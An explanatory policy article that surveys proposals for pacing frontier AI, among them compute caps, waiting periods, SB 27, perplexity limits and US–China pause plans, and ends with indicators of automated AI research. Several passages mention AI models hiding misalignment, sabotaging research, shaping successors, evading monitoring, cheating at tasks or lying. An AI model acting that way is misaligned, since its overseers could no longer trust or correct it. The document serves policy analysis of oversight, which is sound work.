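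Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and would pause AI research as soon as possible to start negotiations. A moderate slowdown makes most sense if alignment is hard enough to need extra time but easy enough that a year or two would make a large difference. If alignment is much harder than that, the argument supports stopping instead.

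### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's proposed law would apply to companies at or near the frontier and has five parts:

- companies assess the risks each time they start training or internally deploying a new frontier model
- government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models
- embedded evaluators work inside the companies
- a speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement
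- the government blocks models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security

The last two parts would slow development directly, but neither would work if companies could misreport what they do, so the September plan put embedded evaluators first. An organisation such as METR would receive lasting access similar to an employee's. Its staff would check that the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and assess both the finished models and how the company trains them.

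If the rule limited research computing power, the evaluators would check that chips listed as serving customers were actually doing so. If it imposed a waiting period, they would examine what a new model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible after some practice, with AI tools helping to read the records.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the arrangement in September and has begun working with evaluators, but because the commitment is voluntary, it could end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot send its supervisor away. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB* that AB 1, a California bill introduced on the same day as SB 27, would put embedded evaluators into state law.

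### Capping research computing power

A frontier developer uses its chips to serve customers, do safety research and make better models. A compute cap limits the share used to make better models, which includes training them, running experiments and running AI agents that do research.

The AI Futures Project would set the cap indirectly. In its example, a company must use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities. The government would measure how fast models were improving and adjust the percentages. Raising the share for outside customers to 100% would turn the cap into a pause, because the company would have no computing power left for training.

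Companies could try to get around the rule by having a customer generate training data and sell it back, so the proposal would ban them from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' conversations. A harder problem is that the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The proposal would address this by making companies publish the code and results of their safety research, so that a company that did capabilities work with those chips would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of research they had to publish, which would make the safety work less useful. The proposal is to start at about 5% and raise the share once the rules work.

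In Kwa's model of automated research, a compute cap reduces *C*, the computing power available for research. The rate of improvement depends on *C* raised to the power ζ, so the cap usually has a proportionally smaller direct effect on that rate than on *C*. If ζ were one half, for example, cutting *C* to a quarter would halve the rate. AI models would also take longer to automate research, which would slow progress further.

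A cap starts to work immediately, and companies can still earn money from the chips. A government would also find it fairly hard to use the cap against one company it dislikes, because the same percentage applies to everyone. The main drawback is that a constant cap gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, whereas the AI Futures Project most wants extra time later, when AI is improving very fast and mistakes would be more dangerous.

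### Waiting periods

A waiting period works better at that later stage. It stops a company from using a new model to develop the next one until a fixed time has passed.

Suppose a company finishes model A on January 1 and needs two months, with A's help, to develop model B. Without a waiting period, B is ready on March 1 and C on May 1. With a three-month waiting period, the company cannot use A for research until April 1. B is ready on June 1, but the company cannot use it for research until September 1, so C is ready on November 1. Each cycle takes five months instead of two, so the company completes 2.4 cycles a year instead of six.

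Adding a wait of *W* months to a research cycle that normally takes *T* months makes the cycle 1 + *W*/*T* times as long. The same wait therefore has a larger proportional effect as research speeds up.

| Research cycle without a wait | Cycle with a three-month wait | Times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9 months | 1.5 |
| 2 months | 5 months | 2.5 |
| 2 weeks | about 3.5 months | about 7 |

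The rule would limit a company to four cycles a year, however fast AI researchers became. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development should therefore expect the rule to burden companies relatively little.

The example exaggerates the effect because staff can continue their research with older models during the wait. Lifland modelled the 60–90 day wait that Amodei suggests for the law, assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to an AI model. The median delay was about two months for full automation of AI research and 3.5–5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work, but the ranges were very wide.

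Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, although safety and security teams may use it. In Lifland's model, continuing this practice throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In Lifland's model, this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

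Waiting periods have two other advantages. The public may get to use a model before its developer relies on it for research, which gives outsiders a chance to find its faults. Waiting also delays the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. For these reasons, the AI Futures Project suggested a much longer wait of perhaps nine months.

The rule needs a clear definition of a new model. Amodei's version covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the rule by releasing many improvements that are each too small to count as significant.

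### Limiting capability directly

Compute caps and waiting periods slow everyone down, including careful companies. Amodei's fifth principle would instead stop particular models when their capabilities had outgrown their safeguards. This would extend the if-then commitments companies already make by giving the government the power to block a model, including one used only inside the company.

In a more precise version from the AI Futures Project, independent assessors with access to each company would estimate the chance that its work over the coming months would lead to a catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that estimate below a limit. In the project's illustration, AI development at full speed carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. The regime might reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, a 40% risk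 works out at about 1% per company per month. The project notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Tying the pace of development to assessed risk would reward companies for safety directly. A company could go faster by adopting a safer but less efficient way of building AI, which a compute cap would not reward. But nobody can measure a 1% risk of AI takeover. Companies would press assessors to report lower figures, and a hostile government could press them to report higher ones for a company it wanted to punish. Recent political interference in CAISI makes that a realistic worry. Caps and waiting periods are cruder, but it is easier to check whether a company has complied with them.

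### California's SB 27

The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27, combines a compute cap with a waiting period. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on December 7, 2026. Its sponsors are California's attorney general and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of its rules in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, so their criticisms are stronger evidence than their praise.

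| Provision | What the bill says | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in 12 months and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations | How to count spending on smaller models that feed into larger ones |
| Compute cap | Limits the share of computing power used for frontier AI research from April 1, 2027 | The percentage, and how each company measures computing power |
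| Waiting period | Bars the use of a new frontier model for AI research from April 1, 2027 | The length |
| Further limits | Lets the state's Office of Emergency Services restrict the rate of progress or require more safety work from July 2027 | What the limits would be |
| Monthly reports | Cover capabilities, staff surveys and the use of computing power | Independent checks until October 2028 |
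| Fines | Up to $1 million or a share of worldwide revenue per violation per day, whichever is greater | The share |

The waiting period begins when a company last changes the model's weights. Suppose legislators set it at 90 days and a company finishes a model on May 1, 2027. The company may immediately sell access to the model, test it, train it further and use it for safety and security, but may not use it for frontier AI research until July 30. If the company improves the model on July 15, it may not use the new version for that research until October 13. Giving every new version its own waiting period deals with the problem of many small improvements.

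The biggest gap is that both main rules exempt models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ calculations. A company could train an efficient model just below that threshold and use it for research the same day. Many leading models are not far above the threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and often far fewer, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

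How soon this gap would matter depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, then in about two years a model trained just below the line would match one that now needs ten times as many calculations. Lifland and colleagues think progress is already much faster than that. They believe that during a wait of several months, a new small model could probably beat the older, larger ones that companies could still use. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

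Enforcement is also weak at first. The companies' figures don't need an independent check until 18 months after the cap begins, and the state agency cannot audit them before then. Companies could choose the counting method that makes their research share look smallest. They might also leave research to start-ups, which could use the newest models without waiting and pass on what they learned.

Even so, Lifland and colleagues think the bill might gain about a year, though they call that estimate quite optimistic. An April start would be very quick for a law, but team member Daniel Kokotajlo expects AI to match the best human AI researchers in May 2027, and the others expect it later that year. Kwa's forecast of 2032 would leave much more time to improve the rules.

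Mowshowitz also endorses the bill but would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. Several OpenAI employees have welcomed it, though one who posts as "roon" has doubts about capping a percentage of computing power. Another bill in Sacramento, stricter than Becker's, would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reported that a draft federal law could override state rules on AI development for three years. Amodei opposes that and believes federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, as Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness,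 even if they comply with the new rules.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

A limit on what models can do would avoid SB 27's problem with efficient small models. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. The suggested measure, perplexity, came from an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier.

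Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, then over *N* fragments:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower values of both are better. OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems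 when it reached about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

Pretraining loss has remained a useful measure of progress while AI has outgrown one benchmark after another, and it reflects better training methods as well as bigger models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR researchers found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. At those rates, six months now reduce loss as much as three and a half years did before. These figures, from a different company and a different measure, are further evidence for Amodei's claim that progress has accelerated.

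Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the data and calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss has a serious flaw as the basis for a limit because it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Kaplan's figures compare OpenAI models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's capability index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) collects some of these figures in a table.

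| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than o3 but a lower score. A loss limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5, the less capable model, and allowed o3.

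Companies could also manipulate the measure by changing the mixture of training data or the format of the test. A company near the limit would want its loss to look worse than it was, so it might leave some code out of pretraining and add it later. Each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the losses are falling but not the losses themselves. An independent evaluator with a secret test could fix this last problem.

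Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which he warns may be more dangerous. Anthropic also warns that companies could spend the delay finding better training methods (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are harder to calculate than loss but much closer to what people worry about.

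OpenAI's proposal also doesn't specify the important numbers yet. The Rupture Brief points out that the proposal names no outside body to check the results. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads its "evolving limits" as a polite way of having no limits. That may be unfair, since any sensible limit would have to change as safeguards improved. But a company that could set its own limit, measure its own loss and approve its own safeguards would face little restriction.

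### What a slowdown would cost

A slowdown would most hurt the people whom better AI could have helped. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a great many people would die because of a one-year delay.

Under the cost-loss rule, the case for a slowdown depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose a slowdown means giving up one year of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe would mean losing a hundred. The slowdown is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, the reduction would be well above that. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the risk of catastrophic misalignment might be zero has no reason to accept even a short delay to reduce that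 risk.

People would keep the AI they already have during a slowdown. Under a compute cap, companies would have more chips to serve customers, and doctors, scientists and businesses could keep learning to use existing models. If the main limit on AI's benefits is how quickly organisations learn to use it, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, most of the benefits over the next few years could still arrive. People who share this view should therefore expect a slowdown to hold back fewer benefits than Amodei expects, even though they see less need for one.

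A strict cap on research also poses a financial risk because it could sharply lower expectations about AI, on which about 40% of the US stock market depends, according to Axios. The modest steps taken so far have not had this effect. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the morning Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the training delay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

### Slowing down alone

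A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up. US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Both companies managed short pauses, but it is unclear whether either could sustain a long one.

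Anthropic has paused only the general release of new frontier models, until it improves its filters against misuse. Kaplan's data include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November, and 机器之心 notes that the newest is clearly more capable than anything Anthropic has released. Holding back releases protects the public from misuse without slowing research inside the company.

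If a law required companies to slow down, those it covered would not lose ground to each other, but they could still lose ground to companies abroad. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that China was four to eight months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. Slowing American developers would therefore slow Chinese developers too. The United States could sustain a slowdown for about a year at most before losing its lead, unless China also agreed to slow down.

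Antitrust law makes a voluntary agreement between companies difficult. Competition authorities are generally suspicious when competitors agree to hold back their products, whatever the reason. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter warned of this problem, and Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Pachocki's proposal might reduce the legal risk by having each company adopt the limits individually, but companies that had publicly agreed on the same limit could still attract the authorities' attention. A limit set by statute, as in SB 27, avoids the problem because the companies don't have to agree on it among themselves.

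### Who gains from slowing down

Critics have suspected Anthropic's motives since June. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) remarks that a pause is convenient for a company that would keep earning billions of dollars in revenue. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, similarly notes that at the time of the September essay, Anthropic was leading the race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. The November essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, as Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

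Whether the leaders would benefit depends on the rule. A percentage cap tends to preserve their advantage, because a company with twice as many chips still has twice as many for research. A waiting period hurts the leader more, because it has to wait before using its best model for research, while rivals can study the public version and catch up. SB 27 would restrict only the largest developers, so it would be a poor way for Anthropic or OpenAI to keep out new competitors. Self-interest can also be a reason to oppose pacing. Parekh reports that Nvidia's chief executive, whose company sells the chips, disagreed with Amodei's first essay.

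Another criticism is that Anthropic helped to create the race it now wants to slow. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company leads others to copy its safety practices. He concedes that a company in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks the industry's best practices are still woefully inadequate. If so, encouraging rivals to copy them does not make up for pushing those rivals to go faster.

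The 14-day wait gives these doubts some support, since it is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum that Amodei recommends for the law, and Anthropic calls it an experiment. But a company that accepted the full 60–90 days alone would slow itself down without slowing its rivals. Legislators can judge the mechanisms without deciding what Amodei's motives are. They will need to be more careful about the numbers, because companies know far more than the state does about which percentages and waiting periods would slow them down. Until October 2028, SB 27 would leave California relying on figures that the companies calculate themselves.

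## The case for stopping first and negotiating

The AI Futures Project supports SB 27 but doesn't think the United States can make AI safe enough by slowing down unilaterally. In a December response to Amodei, Lifland wrote that the project would prefer the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it was serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and would resume development without a deal only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless.

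In the project's illustration, domestic pacing cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40%. In a July interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if governments carry out the project's international plan. These are guesses about slightly different outcomes, but they imply that an international agreement could remove much of the risk that domestic pacing would leave.

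### Why safety might take longer than any lead

The argument depends on the premise that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, longer than any country's lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project estimated about a year. Racing ahead instead would leave only a couple of months for safety work, according to *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the same treaty proposal.

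Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect the work to take years. A capable but misaligned AI might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so researchers could not rely on finding each fault in a test and fixing it. Developers would probably have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart training with a different design. Safer methods may also be slower. Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade would be enough if humans did all the research.

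Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) point to much easier problems that developers had not solved by 2025. Users could still trick leading models into breaking their rules, and models sometimes cheated at tasks or lied to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI agents do badly at open-ended research, which gives the premise some further support. Much safety research is open-ended, while capabilities researchers can use benchmarks to check whether a new training method works, so AI may speed up capabilities research before it speeds up safety research.

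The premise would be much weaker if AI could do most of the safety research. Kokotajlo thinks a billion aligned AI researchers, as good as people and 100 times as fast, could plausibly solve the problem in a few years. Scher and colleagues don't think anyone should count on this, because the first such systems may be misaligned or unable to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build.

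In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a different objection from the writer Maxwell Tabarrok, who argues that safety has improved along with capability and that a pause in 2023 would have taught nobody how to make a model like Claude Mythos safe. Amodei says much the same about 2023 but thinks current models are worth slowing down to study. Tabarrok's argument is stronger against a pause of several decades, during which researchers would have no more capable models to learn from.

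The premise is also hard to disprove, because a safe model and a model hiding its aims would both behave well in tests. A reliable way to detect hidden aims would weaken the case for a long pause much more than good test results do.

### Why stop before AI research is automatic

Scher and colleagues argue against delaying a pause because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous capability. Stopping also gets harder once a company has a model that can do AI research. Before then, governments mainly have to control the training of new models. Afterward, they must also control how people use that model, because it could find more efficient algorithms that make up for limits on hardware. As time passes, AI chips also keep spreading, and governments become more likely to build secret facilities.

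This is the strongest argument for stopping early because it works without a precise forecast. It requires only that a pause becomes much harder to enforce after the milestone and that nobody can be sure of having advance warning of the milestone.

### From a pause to an agreement

| Stage | What it restricts | Who imposes it | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial pause | AI research and development | The United States | As long as the talks last | A deal, or signs that China will race regardless |
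| Plan A | AI above a shared ceiling, which rises to the level of top human experts | The United States and China, each over its own companies | Until about 2040, or longer | High confidence that AI is aligned |
| Plan S | Large training runs, research towards superintelligence and unmonitored groups of chips | A coalition led by the United States and China | Potentially decades | Proven alignment methods and strong controls on misuse |
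| Plan B | US development, and Chinese development as far as the United States can hinder it | The United States | As long as the US lead allows | No agreed condition |

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents Plan A as a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction, and the project's members put the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%.

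The United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips and let each other inspect their data centres. Companies keep training models, but only up to a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. The companies publish their research, which lets outsiders check it and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

Under the plan, the two countries would stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches roughly the level of the best human experts. Scott Alexander, who helped with the project, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that huge numbers of these AIs would then work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres, where people and other AIs would watch them for signs of sabotage. These safeguards would not contain a superintelligence, but the plan's supporters think they could contain human-level AI. If alignment remains unsolved,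 the pause could continue indefinitely.

Alexander also explains why the plan doesn't wait much longer. Arms-control agreements break down. Two successive treaties on US and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The project assumes a country could hide about 1.5% of its computing power, and calculates that a secret programme using it might produce a decisive military advantage after more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let someone train dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide.

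Plan A has its own problem if the agreement fails, because it holds back AI software while computing power keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* notes that computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 under the plan and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed in 2040, countries would resume the race with 10,000 times as much computing power as they had at the start. The project proposes arranging for the new data centres to be destroyed if the deal breaks down. That might work as a deterrent, but each country would have to give up its machines just when it most wanted to keep them.

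### Plan S

The AI Futures Project calls a complete shutdown "Plan S" and links to a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues as an example. The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 27. Some models from 2025 had already exceeded that limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could use up to 10²³ calculations to train existing models further.

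The treaty would also ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. At full theoretical speed, a group of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone could therefore exceed the lower threshold in secret fairly easily, but reaching the upper one would be very slow.

More efficient training would gradually undermine a limit on computing power, as with SB 27. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, then in a little over four years a training run of 10²² calculations could match one that takes 10²⁴ today. The treaty would therefore restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI, and the coalition could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

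The United States and China would run the coalition through an executive council, and each could veto changes to the rules. Either country could therefore block a relaxation it thought dangerous, but also a restriction that new algorithms had made necessary. In an emergency, the coalition's technical head could tighten the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. If a country broke the rules or stayed outside the coalition, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt that country's AI projects.

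The exact conditions for lifting the restrictions are open to negotiation. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a strong alignment field with years of successful results, broad agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. A cautious, globally monitored project would then develop the technology. World leaders might also want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power.

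The AI Futures Project expects such an agreement to be unstable and hard to get countries to join, so it doesn't recommend Plan S. But in a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the plan's creators called it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". Nate Soares, also of MIRI, prefers Plan S because he thinks people working with AI on alignment are likely to settle on wrong answers. Soares thinks the best thing about Plan A is that it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

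### Plan B

If talks fail, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. It would also try to slow China down, which Mowshowitz summarises as sabotage. There would be no shared ceiling, and the time for safety work would depend on the size of the American lead.

The initial pause would use up some of that lead. If talks took six months and then failed, the United States would begin Plan B in a much weaker position. Nuclear arms talks have taken far longer. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the first START treaty in 1991. Stopping first therefore makes the most sense if the pause would make China much more willing to agree, or if talks would quickly show whether a deal is possible.

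### Public calls to stop

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, organised a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reported that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates and the world's two most cited scientists. In polling released at the same time, about two-thirds of American adults opposed creating superintelligence at least until it was shown to be safe and controllable.

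Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that the statement didn't explain how a ban would work. Alexander replied that agreeing on a goal can motivate people to work out the details. Scher and colleagues' treaty, published that November, supplied many of those details. Ball later joined OpenAI and signed the July 2026 letter on pacing.

In a critique that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares argues that that letter badly understated the danger. It opens by saying that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", when experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. Soares says engineers who disagreed that way about a bridge would close it immediately. Soares also sees little use in "security measures" and "oversight" once AI is rapidly improving itself, and thinks the letter should have asked for an option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

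Soares was still glad the letter existed and welcomed its clear warning about automated research. Mowshowitz agrees with the proposed wording but thinks many people would not have signed if the letter had included the word "stop". The letter was a compromise, so its mild language is weak evidence of how worried individual signatories were.

### "Infeasible and undesirable"

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that they couldn't. Lifland mainly disputes that companies can build it safely, because the project doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence.

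According to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), Amodei thinks the United States should pause only if China does too. He thinks the chances of this are "very low" but that "we should try". He and the AI Futures Project both want talks, but the project favors pausing before the talks succeed.

Supporters often complain that critics treat proposals for a mutual pause as if they were unilateral. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirises this habit. That complaint is fair for Plan A and Plan S, but the project's initial pause would be unilateral. It would also slow Chinese developers, who learn a lot from American ones, but this would only reduce the disadvantage of going first, not remove it.

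### Lost cures and growth

A pause could delay medical advances and economic growth. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the project's members are "not exactly de-growthers", but that people must avoid the risks if they want the benefits. He thinks that even if AI stayed at its present level, it would transform society over the next 20 years as much as the internet did. Plan A forecasts a much larger change, with the economy growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans would have jobs, and a public dividend would support everyone else.

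These forecasts are a good reply to people who expect AI to advance very quickly, since even slowed progress would then be extraordinary. They won't persuade anyone who expects AI to develop slowly. The objection is also much stronger against Plan S, which would stop most frontier training, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would forgo useful capabilities and hurt industry and financial markets, but they think even a 10% chance of extinction justifies these losses.

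### The power needed to enforce a halt

The writer Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, calls Plan A well-intentioned but "a recipe for authoritarianism". He argues that it violates at least the spirit of the US constitutional protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. Plan S goes further, because governments would interview researchers, restrict what they could study and use intelligence agencies to check that they complied. Scher and colleagues think this would directly affect thousands or tens of thousands of people.

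They admit that governments could abuse such powers, but expect the present course to be worse. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries could limit abuse of the treaty.

That comparison is only as strong as the forecast of superintelligence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would oppose the plan if he were sure that AI was a normal technology, and would lean towards it if he were sure that superintelligence was coming in 2030. Because he is unsure, he suggests that both sides agree in advance on triggers for considering a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or an extremely severe pandemic. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have ignored many earlier red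 lines. Triggers like these could also come after AI had automated its own research, too late for anyone who wants to stop before then.

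## Whether indicators would reveal automated AI research in time

Every plan except an immediate halt depends on somebody noticing that automated AI research is close. The indicator has to change well before the milestone arrives. It also has to be hard to game, since a company that faces restrictions at a certain reading has a reason to stay below it. And people outside the company have to be able to see it, or governments get no warning.

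Few measurements meet all of these conditions. Anyone can follow public benchmarks, but companies can train their models to do well on them. Records of how a company's researchers work are much closer to what governments want to know, but the company holds them and may publish them late or never. Suppose an internal signal appears 12 months before the milestone and the company discloses it four months later. A law that then takes nine months to pass would come into force a month after the milestone.

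### Mapping which milestones underpin others

Work on this problem goes back to *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone. In their method, experts start from a transformative event, such as AI that matches people at most tasks, and list the milestones AI would have to pass to get there. The experts then draw a causal map together, with an arrow from milestone A to milestone B wherever reaching A would make B easier. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a canary, because reaching it would bring many others closer.

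Suppose the experts think better memory would help AI learn from experience, manage long projects and keep track of large experiments. Memory would then deserve much closer monitoring than skill at a board game that the map doesn't connect to any other ability. The method's main weakness is that the map includes only the routes the experts thought of.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), names three capabilities that would make good canaries for automated AI research, although it doesn't use the term. A highly automated research process would probably need AI that can reliably complete tasks lasting several months, handle "messy" tasks with vague goals and a lot of context, and pick up new skills as it works. Only task length had a well-developed measure when the report appeared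 in January.

### GovAI's 14 metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British research organisation GovAI, proposed 14 metrics. They cover how much of AI research AI is doing, whether AI is improving faster as a result, and whether people can still supervise the work. The paper defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much people achieve. Automation could narrow this gap because AI leaves detailed logs of what it does, but it could also widen it because AI can produce far more work than people have time to check.

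| Group | What it covers | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; how often monitoring catches planted sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; how quickly the computing power needed for a given score falls | Partly public, but realistic sabotage tests need the company's own systems |
| Surveys | How much staff think AI speeds up their work; what part AI plays in major decisions | The company |
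| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; attempts by AI to subvert research | The company |
| Organisation | Number and performance of researchers; how the company divides its computing power; capital share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval | The company, though outsiders can estimate headcount and the use of computing power |

The capital share is the easiest of the company metrics to calculate, because the figures are already in the accounts:

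$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{computing costs of AI research}}{\text{total spending on AI research}} \times 100$$

A rise in a company's capital share, the fraction of its spending that goes to computing, could mean that the company is paying for computing power to do work it used to pay people to do. It could also mean that training runs have become bigger or chips more expensive. The share also becomes less sensitive to computing spending as it rises. A company that spends $9 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else has a capital share of 90%. Doubling its computing budget would raise that share by less than five percentage points. Governments would learn more from the ratio of computing costs to other costs, which would double from 9 to 18.

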